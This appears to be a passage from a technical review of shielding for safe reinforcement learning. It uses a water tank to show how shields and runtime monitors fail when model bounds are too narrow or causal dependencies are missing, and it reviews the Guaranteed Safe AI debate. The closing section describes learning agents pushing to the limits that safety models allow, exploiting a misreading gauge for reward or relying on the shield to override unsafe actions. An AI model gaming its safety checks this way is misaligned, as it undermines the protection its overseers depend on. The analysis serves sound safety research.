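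In their two most random examples, they simulate 20 times from each sample state. Suppose each second of filling has a 1% chance of a surge, and the tool runs 20 simulations for the open valve at each whole-litre level. The probability that all 20 simulations at a given level miss the surge is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The shield model would therefore include the surge at roughly one level in five and rule it out at the others, with chance alone determining which levels include it.

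The tool also lets the user omit variables from the grid. A simulation needs a value for every variable, so the tool gives each omitted one its value in the initial state. If the tank's model starts with an outflow of 1 litre a second, this fixes the outflow at 1 and raises the limit for opening to 96. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the shield unsound. As a rule of thumb, they recommend omitting only variables that always have the same value when the agent acts, or that merely track performance. Both kinds appear in their main example, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing. A clock is always at zero when the player acts, and a counter records the number of hits.

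The user also has to set the bounds of the grid by stating how high and how fast the ball can get. A simulation that leaves this range ends in a dummy cell. By default the tool then reports an error, but the user can instead declare leaving the range safe or unsafe, or have the tool decide by sampling states outside it. In the ball example, the sampled states included a ball that had stopped 22 metres above the ground, which may be impossible. The tool therefore treated leaving the range as unsafe, and its shield forbade hitting a ball that was already moving fast. Declaring leaving the range safe gave a more permissive shield, but that shield offers no protection beyond the grid.

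After training an agent behind the permissive shield, Brorholt and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 120 seconds each. The ball never came to rest, which puts the probability of failure in a run below 0.053% with 99% confidence. This is good evidence that the gaps between samples did little harm in the simulated system. It is not evidence about a real ball, because the test runs come from the same simulation model as the shield and would not include a surge that the model omits.

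### Shields learned from experience

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) computes a shield without a simulation model. While the agent learns, an algorithm records its actions and the environment's responses, builds an automaton from these records and computes a shield from it. The algorithm repeats this regularly as new data arrive.

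To generalise from the data, the algorithm merges states that appear to behave alike. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried in one state because that action had bad consequences in a similar state. The standard version of the algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so it merges states that are different and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the records contain a sufficiently long sequence that occurs from both.

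Their construction sends every missing transition, meaning a response that has not occurred yet, to an extra state that counts as safe. An action remains blocked if any recorded response to it leads to a violation, but an unrecorded response cannot block it. They chose this because a shield that blocked every untried action would prevent the exploration it is supposed to learn from.

For the tank, this makes the assumed bound the largest inflow the agent has already met in a similar state. If only inflows of 1 litre have occurred near the top of the tank, an inflow of 2 litres there counts as safe, and the shield may allow opening at 96. The shield becomes stricter only after the agent overflows the tank, or at least comes close to doing so in a state that the algorithm merges with this one.

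Waga and colleagues prove that their shield is safe if the learned automaton allows everything the real system does. They also argue that the shield becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every available action and the training episodes are long enough. Neither result guarantees safety early in training, and undesired behaviour still occurred in the experiments. Averaged over 30 trainings, the shield reduced the number of episodes with undesired behaviour from about 7,000 to 5,600 in a grid world with a second robot, and by about 77% in a car-racing game. Such a shield is useful where crashes are tolerable, but it is not a substitute for a conservative model where they must not happen.

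### When a departure from the model counts as a win

In both methods, the designer decides how to treat behaviour outside the model. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same decision in the rules of their safety game. A position in the game is a pair (q, m), where q is the state of the specification automaton and m is the state of the model automaton:

```
(q, m) counts as safe   if q is a safe state of the specification,
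                        or m is the error state of the model
```

The second condition produces the "paradise" state described earlier. Once an inflow exceeds the assumed bound and the level leaves the predicted range, the correctness proof no longer applies.

When the agent opens the valve at 93, the model allows levels 93 to 95 after one second. The surge takes the tank to 96, so the model automaton enters its error state and the shield stops blocking any actions. Closing the valve at once would save the tank, but the shield does not require it. The shield also permits keeping the valve open for two more seconds, which can bring the level to 100.

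The protection also ends after a harmless surge. Suppose the level jumps from 50 to 53 on Monday. On Tuesday the agent tries to open the valve at level 99, and the shield allows it because the game is still in the paradise state. The designer can easily avoid this failure by having the shield read the current level, valve setting and remaining hold after a departure from the bound, then resume from the corresponding state of the game. Level 53 with two seconds of hold remaining is well inside the winning region, so full protection returns for as long as the inflow stays within its bound. Level 96 with two seconds remaining is a losing state, so resuming there does not help.

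Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesizing robust systems*, observe that synthesis methods generally allow arbitrary behaviour once their assumptions fail. For temporary violations, their paper instead requires the system to return to normal operation with as few errors as possible. At level 96, a controller built this way could close the valve early, which breaks the hold rule once but prevents the overflow. However, there is no agreed best way to deal with failing assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, set out four goals for handling them, review several proposals and argue that each falls short in at least one respect.

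### Errors that depend on the control signal

The size of a surge does not depend on what the agent does. Other errors in a model do depend on it, and a fixed range for each step describes them badly. Suppose the tank's valve responds half a second late. If u(t) is the inflow that the agent has commanded at time t, the real inflow is u(t − ½), and the error is

```
w(t) = u(t − ½) − u(t)
```

After the agent closes a valve that passes 2 litres a second, w is 2 for half a second, and after it opens the valve, w is −2 for the same time. If a designer modelled w as a disturbance that can take any value from −2 to 2 at any time, the opponent could cancel the inflow of an open valve forever or keep water running through a closed one, and no shield would exist.

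A real delay cannot do this, because it only shifts water in time. Apart from sign, the sum of all errors up to a given moment equals the inflow that the agent commanded during the last half second, which is at most 1 litre. The limit of 93 for opening stays correct, since a valve that opens late also closes late and still lets in at most 6 litres. Only the rule for an open valve that is free to move changes. The valve now has to close at 97 instead of 98, because another second could bring the level to 99, and one more litre would flow in after the command to close.

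The designer can include this late litre in the tank's model because the valve never passes more than 2 litres a second. With a motor or a variable-speed pump, the error grows with the command. A safety filter, the usual name in control engineering for a component that corrects a controller's commands, can then increase the error. Because its correction arrives late, the system comes closer to danger than predicted. The filter responds with a stronger command, which produces a larger error.

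Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, show this for a filter based on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus its squared radius. The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while ensuring that

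```
dh/dt ≥ −α·h
```

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary h = 0, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it never crosses. In their example, a point mass moves across a plane and has to avoid a circular obstacle. Because the command sets its acceleration and not its speed, they use a version of the condition with second derivatives. The filter works as intended in the model. When they add a delay of 0.13 seconds without telling the filter, the commands start to oscillate near the obstacle and the mass cuts slightly into it. Longer delays lead to larger violations.

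Their solution is to bound the error relative to the command over time, with no limit on its size at any single moment:

```
∫₀ᵀ e^(αt) · ( z(t)² − w(t)² ) dt  ≥  0      for every T ≥ 0
```

Here z is the command u after it passes through a known linear filter F. In the simplest case, with α = 0 and z = u, the error's total energy (the integral of its square) never exceeds that of the command. Control engineers call such a limit on the ratio of output to input a gain bound. The filter F lets the bound vary with frequency, which matters because a short delay hardly affects a slowly changing command but can reverse a rapidly changing one.

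To use the bound, Seiler and colleagues choose a positive number λ and strengthen the filter's condition to

```
dh/dt ≥ −α·h + λ·( z² − w² )      for every possible w
```

Multiplying by e^(αt) and rearranging shows that the derivative of h·e^(αt) is at least λ·e^(αt)·(z² − w²). Under the gain bound, the integral of the right-hand side is never negative, so h(T) is at least h(0)·e^(−αT). A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe.

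The filter doesn't have to know w, because it can insert the worst value. For a single input that changes dh/dt by g per unit, the worst w is −g/(2λ). The filter then has to keep the value of dh/dt predicted without the error above −α·h by a margin of

```
g² / (4λ) + λ·z²
```

The first term forces the system to keep its distance even if the controller does nothing. The second grows with the command, as the error does. A small λ makes the first term large and leads to wide detours, while a large λ penalizes strong commands so heavily that the filter may find no command that meets the condition. Seiler and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the commands are unlimited, so the proof holds only if a solution exists.

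In their simulation with λ = 0.1, the mass takes a wider path around the obstacle, doesn't enter it, and oscillates less. This is one simulated example, and the gain bound is still an assumption. They chose F by comparing it with ten delays of up to 0.13 seconds, so a real delay of 0.3 seconds could still break the guarantee. The method improves the form of the bound, which now fits how a delay behaves.

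Even a gain bound of this kind does not cover errors that accumulate. Suppose the tank has no level gauge, and the shield calculates the level by adding up the readings of two flow meters. If the readings are off by a total of 0.01 litres a second, the calculated level is wrong by 1 litre after 100 seconds and by 36 litres after an hour. The meter error stays small and constant while the level error keeps growing, so no fixed ratio between them can serve as a bound. The designer has to reset the calculation regularly, for example with a float that marks one level exactly.

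Engineers can also estimate the error during operation. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines a safety filter with an observer that estimates the disturbance, refining the estimate over time. The filter uses this estimate to predict where a backup controller would take the system, and the paper proves that the resulting controllers are safe. In the tank, an estimate could reveal a lasting rise in pressure, but not a surge that begins after the valve has opened.

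### Comparing the model with the real tank

The most direct way to find an inadequate bound is to compare the model's predictions with the real system's behavior. In conformance testing, engineers do this before deployment by operating the real tank, recording each abstract state x, action a and next abstract state x′, and checking whether x′ lies in the set F(x, a) that the folded model allows.

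Such tests let the engineers control variables that the shield has no access to. They can shut every tap in the house, so that no outflow hides a large inflow, and run the test at night, when the mains pressure is highest. They can also disable the pressure regulator to see what happens when it fails.

Without such deliberate stress, engineers learn little about rare events from a test. If an hour of filling passes without a surge, they can be 95% confident that surges occur in fewer than about one in 1,200 seconds of filling, assuming that the seconds are independent. A tank that fills for ten minutes a day could therefore still have a surge about every two days. If surges come in clusters, the test supports an even weaker conclusion.

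A runtime monitor makes the same comparison while the system operates. Each step of the soundness proof's induction requires only that the next abstract state lie in F(x, a). The proof therefore covers every step so far as long as the monitor has found no departure, whatever the inflow really was. After a departure, the designer can no longer rely on the proof but may still be able to prevent an accident.

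After the surge at level 93, the monitor reads 96, where the model allowed at most 95. This leaves two seconds to act, but the three-second hold on the valve forbids the only useful action. The warning therefore helps only if the designer lets the safety system break the hold. That is an easy choice for the tank, since a little wear on the valve is better than a flood. In other systems, the constraint is physical and the designer cannot waive it. For example, a car is already going too fast when its driver discovers halfway through a bend that the road is icier than assumed.

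The designer could instead have the monitor switch to a stricter shield that assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres. With the valve open and two seconds to go, the stricter shield is safe up to level 93, since 93 + 6 = 99. A surge during the first second leaves the tank at 93 or below only if the agent opened the valve at 90 or below. But the stricter shield would have imposed that same limit of 90 from the start, so the switch is guaranteed to come in time only if the agent already obeys the wider bound. Switching late still protects every later filling.

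The monitor can also miss a surge. If 3 litres flow in while the household draws 1, the level rises by 2, which the model allows. The tank is still in a state that the proof covers, so no harm is done in that second, but the monitor gives no warning. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93, the inflow stays at 3, and the household draws 1 litre in each of the first two seconds only. The level rises from 93 to 95, then to 97 and finally to 100. The monitor detects no departure from the model until the tank overflows. A flow meter on the inlet would have revealed the surge after one second.

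Monitoring works much better against changes that last and begin while the tank is far from its limits. If the regulator fails and the inflow stays at 3, the monitor detects the fault in any second when the tank is being filled and nothing flows out. If the outflow is independently 0 or 1 litre each second, with equal probability, ten seconds of filling from level 20 give a more than 99.9% chance of detecting the fault, long before the water gets near the top.

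The designer still has to decide what the shield should assume after a departure. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, give a robot built-in recovery transitions, which let it continue towards its goals after a violated assumption whenever possible. They also start from a set of candidate assumptions about the environment and update it when an observation contradicts it. In the tank, a rise of 3 litres would increase the bound from 2 to 3, but that observation doesn't rule out a rise of 4. And if the household draws 2 litres a second even once, no shield exists under the updated outflow bound.

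### Tolerating a limited number of violations

If a designer can neither widen a bound nor rely on it, they can look for a controller that tolerates as many violations of the bound as possible. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) introduced this approach for safety games. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended it to many other kinds of specification.

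A game can include extra transitions, called disturbance edges, that can override the agent's move and that the opponent does not control. They represent rare events, with no assumption about how often they occur. A strategy is k-resilient if it wins whenever fewer than k disturbances happen, so a 1-resilient strategy is an ordinary winning strategy and a 3-resilient one wins despite up to two disturbances. The resilience of a state is the largest k that any strategy achieves from there.

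Neider and colleagues distinguish states by whether the agent can survive some fixed number of disturbances from them, any finite number, or infinitely many. For safety specifications, the last two categories are the same, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many disturbances.

In the 100-litre tank, an agent that never opens the valve above 90 survives any number of 3-litre surges, so the wider bound is enough. Resilience helps in a tank that overflows at 10 litres. With the normal flows, the agent may open the valve at levels up to 3 and close it from 4, so a shield exists. If the model allows a surge every second, three seconds of filling can add 9 litres. The tank can then overflow even from level 1, so the specification is unrealizable.

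The algorithm computes resilience by giving states ranks, starting from the losing states of the ordinary game, which get rank 0. It then alternates between two rules:

- If a single disturbance can lead from a state to one of rank r, the state's rank is at most r + 1.
- If the opponent can force the system into states of rank r or lower by normal moves, the state's rank is at most r.

In the small tank, a disturbance raises the level by 3 litres in a second with the valve open. For an open valve that cannot close yet, the levels get these ranks:

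| Seconds the valve must stay open | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 to 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | 8, 9 | 7 | none | 1 to 6 |

All other winning states have rank 3. Level 4 with two seconds to go has rank 2, because one surge leads to level 7 with one second to go, which has rank 1.

The ordinary shield treats opening the valve at levels 1, 2 and 3 as equally safe. According to the ranks, opening at 3 tolerates no surge, because the level may reach 5 after one second of normal filling. Opening at 2 tolerates one surge, and opening at 1 tolerates two. An optimally resilient controller therefore lets the water fall to level 1 before opening the valve. A designer who wants a shield instead of a complete controller can allow every action that keeps the rank above a chosen minimum.

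The shield doesn't have to count surges for this, since the ranks depend only on the current state. With the limited opponent of Mannor and colleagues, the shield would have to track how many interventions remain. Neider and colleagues also show that a strategy does just as well without being told about disturbances. It can detect those that change the outcome by comparing the actual next state with the intended one, and can ignore the rest. For example, it can ignore a surge that coincides with an outflow of 1, because the level rises by an amount that normal filling could also produce.

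In finite games, finding an optimally resilient strategy adds only polynomial overhead to solving the game without disturbances, as summarised in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019).

Samuel and colleagues generate the disturbance edges automatically for systems with continuous states. The designer specifies a normal range of disturbances and a larger range for occasional spikes. The method computes a finite model for each range and marks the transitions that appear only in the second model as disturbance edges. The resulting controller satisfies the specification under normal disturbances and approximately maximises the number of spikes it can withstand. The coffee robot, for example, would keep away from door frames where possible.

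An alternative to the resilient controller is to assign the spikes a low probability, but such probabilities are often hard to obtain. A high overall probability of success also doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed when there are no spikes, whereas the resilient controller does.

Resilience still depends on a bound, because someone has to state how large a spike can be. The small tank's game has no disturbance edge for a surge of 4 litres. Opening at level 1 happens to survive one such surge, since 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9, but the ranks do not guarantee this.

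The count also covers the whole run, although the small tank recovers after every filling and survives any number of surges as long as no more than two fall within one hold. A broken pressure regulator is much more dangerous than scattered surges, because it can cause a surge in each of the hold's three seconds. Treating those surges as separate rare events makes the controller look safer than it is. If the designer considers this failure plausible, a tank that overflows at 11 litres would be enough, since three surges after opening at level 1 raise the water only to 10.

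## Causal dependencies that the model does not contain

A 3-litre surge exceeds the tank model's inflow bound of 2 litres a second. Other failures have no corresponding bound in the model. For example, in the model no water passes through a valve after the command to close it, so there is no range for the flow if the valve stays open. This is a missing dependency, a real causal influence for which the shield model allows no effect.

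### Absent arrows and narrow ranges

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. The tank's shield model amounts to four arrows:

```
current level       → next level
valve command       → next level
inflow and outflow  → next level
next level          → gauge reading
```

A missing dependency has no arrow in the graph, whereas a bound that is too small leaves the arrow in place but makes its range too narrow. The tank's graph has no arrow from the valve's wear to the next level or from the heater to the gauge reading.

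Mathematically, an absent arrow is a range of width zero, and the soundness proof fails in the same way whenever the real next level falls outside the allowed set. In practice, engineers can look up a bound, question it, widen it and test the tank at its limit, but they can do none of this for an influence that nobody has thought of. The resilience ranks of Neider and colleagues don't help either, because the designer has to supply an edge for each kind of disturbance.

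Engineers can search for missing arrows among the variables they have listed by checking whether each variable influences each of the others, but this cannot reveal an influence from a variable they left out. With eight variables (level, valve command, actual valve position, inflow, outflow, mains pressure, heater and gauge), there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible arrows to check.

A missing dependency can be harmless. Suppose nobody listed the garden tap, which draws up to 0.2 litres a second, and the taps in the house together draw at most 0.8. The assumed outflow of 0 to 1 litre a second still covers all the taps, so the shield stays sound.

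### Four gaps in the tank's model

A modeler who writes the transitions by hand may account for a variable in some of them and forget it in others. Suppose the model includes the outflow while the valve stays closed, but assumes that the level doesn't change during the second when the valve closes. In the model, the tank then loses at most 2 litres during the three-second hold, so the shield allows the valve to close at level 3. But a household that draws 1 litre every second empties the tank by the end of the hold.

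Everyone involved knew about the outflow, and a single graph for all actions would have shown the arrow. The engineers therefore need to check each variable against each action separately. The folding formula does this automatically, but only if they apply it to every state and action.

**The agent can influence the supply.** Suppose a booster pump feeds the tank and can deliver at most 2 litres a second, but only up to 1.4 after a long rest. Each time the valve opens, the pump speeds up and adds 0.1 litres a second. If the next filling follows at once, four fifths of the earlier increase remains. The previous controller filled the tank only every few hours, so the engineers never measured more than 1.5 litres a second. The shield allows the valve to open at 95 if it uses 1.5 as the bound.

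A new agent may learn to fill the tank in short bursts while someone is bathing. The inflow then reaches 1.5, 1.58, 1.64 and 1.70 litres a second in the first four fillings. If the fourth starts at level 95 just as the bather turns off the tap, the tank takes in 5.1 litres and overflows. A test of three or fewer fillings would not have revealed the problem.

If the engineers had used the pump's physical maximum instead, the limit would be 93 and the agent could switch as often as the hold rule allows. The model would still not represent the valve command's effect on the inflow, but it wouldn't need to, because the opponent could choose 2 litres a second at any time.

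The engineers knew that the valve wears, since wear is the reason for the three-second hold, but the model omits it. At level 99, with the valve open and free to move, the shield allows only closing, after which the model predicts a level of 98 or 99. If the worn valve sticks open and nobody draws any water, 2 litres flow in and the level is 101 a second later. The agent has no better choice, since the only other action is to leave the valve open.

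The heater's energy consumption was an earlier example of a variable that a modeler can delete because it doesn't affect the water level. But suppose the running heater warms the gauge until it reads 2 litres too low. When the real level is 95 litres, the gauge shows 93, so the shield allows the valve to open, and three seconds of filling bring the level to 101.

Every change in the real level stays within the model's predictions. The readings may too, since a real rise of 2 litres that shows as 1 looks like ordinary filling while someone draws water. A monitor that compares readings with the model may therefore not detect a problem before the tank overflows. If the engineers know the size of the drift, they can lower the limit for opening to a reading of 91. To detect the drift, they need a second gauge or a float that the heater does not affect.

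### Can nondeterminism cover unknown causes?

Folding replaces causes by their effects, which suggests a way to deal with causes that nobody knows. The argument has four premises:

- The soundness proof requires only that the real next state lie in the allowed set, whatever brought it about.
- Every unknown cause acts by changing the next abstract state.
- A modeler can make the allowed sets as large as necessary.
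- In the enlarged model, the agent can still stay safe.

If all four hold, a shield computed from the enlarged model is sound against unknown causes as well as known ones.

The proof does not depend on causes, which is why the garden tap did no harm. But not every cause acts through the next state. The sticking valve does, but the heater acts on the reading, and the technician's lock from the earlier discussion of soundness removes an action. The sets can always be enlarged, but it does not follow that the agent can still stay safe.

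Suppose the modeler lets a closed valve pass up to 2 litres a second at any time, to cover leaks, backflow and sticking. The level then changes by −1 to +2 litres a second with the valve closed and by 0 to +2 with it open, so no action prevents a rise. The opponent can overflow the tank from level 1 within 50 seconds, and from every other level sooner, so the winning region is empty.

A smaller leak only delays this. At 0.01 litres a second, with nobody drawing water, the level takes 9,900 seconds (2.75 hours) to rise from 1 to 100 litres. The folded model allows the taps to stay shut forever, although a real household would use some water in that time. Any leak that can continue without limit therefore rules out a shield, however small the leak.

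The same difficulty arises for every specification about the environment. A shield needs a winning region W in which every state x has an action a with F(x, a) ⊆ W. Relying on this condition means assuming that no influence, known or unknown, can take the system from x to a state outside W when the agent takes action a. For the tank, it means assuming that there cannot be a rise from 99 after the valve closes. A useful shield has to rely on some assumptions of this kind, and adding nondeterminism to the model can only reduce their number.

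Specifications that concern only the agent's own commands are an exception. The shield can enforce a rule that each command must stay unchanged for three seconds whatever the environment does, because it only has to count. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows for this case. It proposes certifying AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Its scale for world models runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and the top level uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Without a world model, the paper notes, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not the effects of those outputs, which are what "Level < 100" concerns.

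### Assuming that few things fail at once

Designers can allow each fault but limit its extent. If a valve can stick open for at most k seconds after a command to close, the tank may gain 2k litres more than planned, so the limit for opening falls from 93 to 93 − 2k:

| Longest time the valve can stick, in seconds | Highest level for opening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93 |
| 1 | 91 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 20 | 53 |
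| 46 | 1 |
| 47 or more | none |

A large tank can therefore tolerate quite a long fault, provided there is a justified limit on how long the fault can last. A spring that forces the valve shut might justify such a limit.

Designers can also assume that only one fault occurs at a time. A limit of 91 covers a valve that sticks for one second, since 91 + 8 = 99. It also covers a gauge that reads 2 litres too low, since the real level is then 93 and three seconds of filling bring it to 99. If both faults occur during the same filling, the level reaches 101. To cover both faults together, designers would have to lower the limit to 89.

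Könighofer and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to sensor and actuator failures instead of assuming the worst. They add that a failure with even a small chance of happening at each moment will happen eventually, so a guarantee based on these probabilities usually has to cover a limited period, such as a mission or the life of a battery. If a valve sticks in one of 100,000 closings and closes 100 times a day, it has about a 31% chance of sticking at least once in a year.

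These assumptions help only with faults the designer has listed. A designer who has never considered that the heater might affect the gauge will not assign that fault a duration or a probability.

### Monitoring effects instead of listing causes

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the problem that a model's list of environment variables may be incomplete. Formal verification has traditionally succeeded on systems such as device drivers, where the interface between system and environment is well defined and engineers can usually treat the environment as nondeterministic. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables the model needs. Even when the variables are known, a nondeterministic model is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

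Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling, which works backwards from the system and its specification to look for assumptions about the environment. These assumptions must be enough to guarantee that the system meets its specification, and the system must be able to check them efficiently while it runs. The weakest such assumptions are ideal, but the authors accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor or to explain to a human operator. They report that extracting such assumptions has worked in simple cases and that practical use requires more research.

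For the tank, the weakest assumption that preserves the soundness proof is that every permitted action leads to another state in the winning region. A jump from 50 to 53 litres doesn't violate it. When a transition does violate it, the tank is already in a state from which the opponent can force a failure. Checking the stronger assumption that the level never rises while the valve is closed gives an earlier warning. If the valve sticks open at level 50 and 2 litres a second flow in, the gauge shows a rise after one second, 24 seconds before the tank overflows. Engineers can also test the valve by having the agent close it every morning at a low level.

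Such an assumption describes an effect without specifying its cause. A stuck valve, backflow through a mixer tap or a burst pipe above the tank would each violate it, even if nobody had listed these faults. This is an advantage over a list of faults, but only for effects that the sensors show, so it would not help with the drifting gauge.

Assumptions can also be too strict to be useful. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applied KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software with physical motion, to a neural network that drives a simulated car. It also used justified speculative control, a method related to shielding that restricts the agent only while the observed behaviour fits the model. In early tests, the simulator differed so much from the model that the check for this fit would have switched the protection off in most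 states. The researchers therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the car was in the set of states that the proof covers.

For the tank, their relaxed check would test whether the state is in the winning region, while the original check would test whether the last step was in F(x, a). The relaxed check keeps the shield running, but the proof assumes that every step follows the model, so the proof no longer guarantees that the next permitted action is safe.

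### Adding variables after surprises

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider incomplete models inevitable, partly because of two old problems in artificial intelligence. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work. For example, closing the valve stops the water only if the valve has power, isn't worn and has no grit in it. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every indirect effect of an action, such as what repeated filling does to a pump.

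Some gaps therefore become visible only in use. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues say this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The developers later added the knowledge that edging forward can startle the birds.

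This kind of repair works well when the surprise wastes only a few minutes. A tank that overflows, however, has already violated its specification, and the event may not reveal which variable is missing. A reading of 101 just after a close command could come from a sticking valve, backflow or a faulty gauge, each of which needs a different repair. For safety-critical effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues expect developers to redesign the model and evaluate the system extensively before using it again. One of their own methods lets a running agent learn from feedback, but they consider it unsuitable for such effects because it prioritizes the assigned task.

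They are also concerned with a wider class of harms. A car that drives fast through a puddle and splashes pedestrians may satisfy its safety specification, because the specification doesn't cover splashing. Similarly, the tank's agent might keep the neighbours awake with banging pipes. A perfect model of the pipes would not prevent this, because the shield enforces only the specification.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they gather experience, while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites work on learning models with measurable abstraction error. Measuring this error can reveal that the model is missing something wherever the agent has been, but it gives much less information about level 99 if the agent has never closed the valve there.

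### Protection that does not depend on the model

An overflow pipe near the top of the tank can prevent overflows even from causes that nobody has listed. If it can drain water faster than water could ever flow in, the tank does not overflow, whether the valve sticks, the gauge drifts or the pump speeds up. The pipe also makes a shield possible again for the model in which a closed valve may leak 2 litres a second, because the agent can then open the valve at any level and the only remaining danger is running dry. Sizing the pipe still requires a bound, but only on the total inflow.

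A second valve in series with the first also helps, though less than it may appear to. In the usual calculation, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, if two redundant components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². Two valves that each stick in one of 1,000 closings would then both stick in one of a million. But suppose a tenth of the failures come from grit in the water, which blocks both valves at once. Both valves then stick in about one of 10,000 closings, a hundred times as often. Assuming independence leaves out the arrow from the grit to both valves, so adding the backup has created another place where the model can omit a dependency.

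### The dispute over world models

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues would rule out missing dependencies by definition, because it requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, so they recommend treating it as nondeterministic. The verifier then has to check every behaviour in a set, as it does with the household's outflow.

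Critics doubt that anyone can meet this requirement outside a computer. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit that could have stopped the software. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect verification would leave the other 80%. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong.

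*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, answers both. It argues that the model needs to be accurate but not exact, so a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. This is a good answer to Dickson, who had argued that the necessary measurements of the initial state would be out of reach. The tank's shield, for example, works without any measurement of the outflow.

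It is a weaker answer to the problem of unknown causes, as the reply's own example from biology shows. According to the reply, we can guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a human body, by checking that none of the virus's proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. In Hardin and Kurshan's terms, this check puts a fence at the cell's surface. The check is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

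Dickson notes that a harmful sequence could bypass this barrier by entering a cell's DNA through gene editing. This is consistent with the narrow claim that a virus cannot infect people by itself, but not with a claim that the sequence is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a large share of human RNA is still unknown, so there may be other paths that are still unidentified.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair comparison between strategies, since testing also assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the tests. But a model makes some assumptions much more explicit than others. A reader of the tank's model can see that it assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres a second, but has to think of heat to notice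 that it also assumes heat does not affect the gauge.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include the remaining doubt in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

For the tank, with one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this gives about 92% for a day and practically nothing for a year. A guarantee of 99% for a year would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one wrong step in a hundred years. The formula is correct, but ε has to be estimated separately. Engineers can estimate how often a known type of valve sticks. For causes they have not identified, they have only the records of similar tanks, whose controllers may have behaved differently.

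In another objection that the reply quotes, Tom Dietterich writes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because nobody can fully quantify what they don't know. The reply proposes letting a powerful controller run the system only while a simple backup controller could still bring it back to safety, so the proof has to cover just a few steps at a time. If the model turns out to be wrong, the backup takes over. For the tank, the model would then have to be right for a shorter time. But if the backup can stop the water only with the same worn valve, it fails together with the main controller.

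### Whether learning makes gaps easier to reach

A missing dependency does no damage until the system reaches a state where it affects safety. Suppose a valve sometimes sticks open for one second, and this can overflow the tank only if the agent opened the valve at level 92 or 93. A controller that opens the valve equally often at every level from 4 to 93 opens it at one of those two levels in 2 of 90 fillings. If a fuller tank earns more reward, a learning agent may open the valve at 93 every time, so a stuck valve could cause an overflow 45 times as often.

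Learning tends to push agents towards the limits in this way. In the wind experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, for example, the drones still flew between the buildings. Alshiekh and colleagues also point out that if a shield replaces unsafe actions and the agent receives the reward that the replacement earned, an optimal policy can include unsafe choices. The tank's agent could choose to open the valve at every level and rely on the shield to override it at the limit. The tank would then spend much of its time at levels where an effect of 1 or 2 litres that is missing from the model causes an overflow.

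The agent also learns causal dependencies that the shield model lacks, often by design. The tank's agent, for example, has to learn how the heating cost depends on the water level. Suppose a fuller tank is cheaper to heat and the gauge reads 2 litres low while the heater runs. Filling the tank while the heater runs then lets the real level go higher, which lowers the heating cost and earns more reward. The agent will learn by trial and error to fill the tank at those times, even if nothing in it represents the gauge's error.

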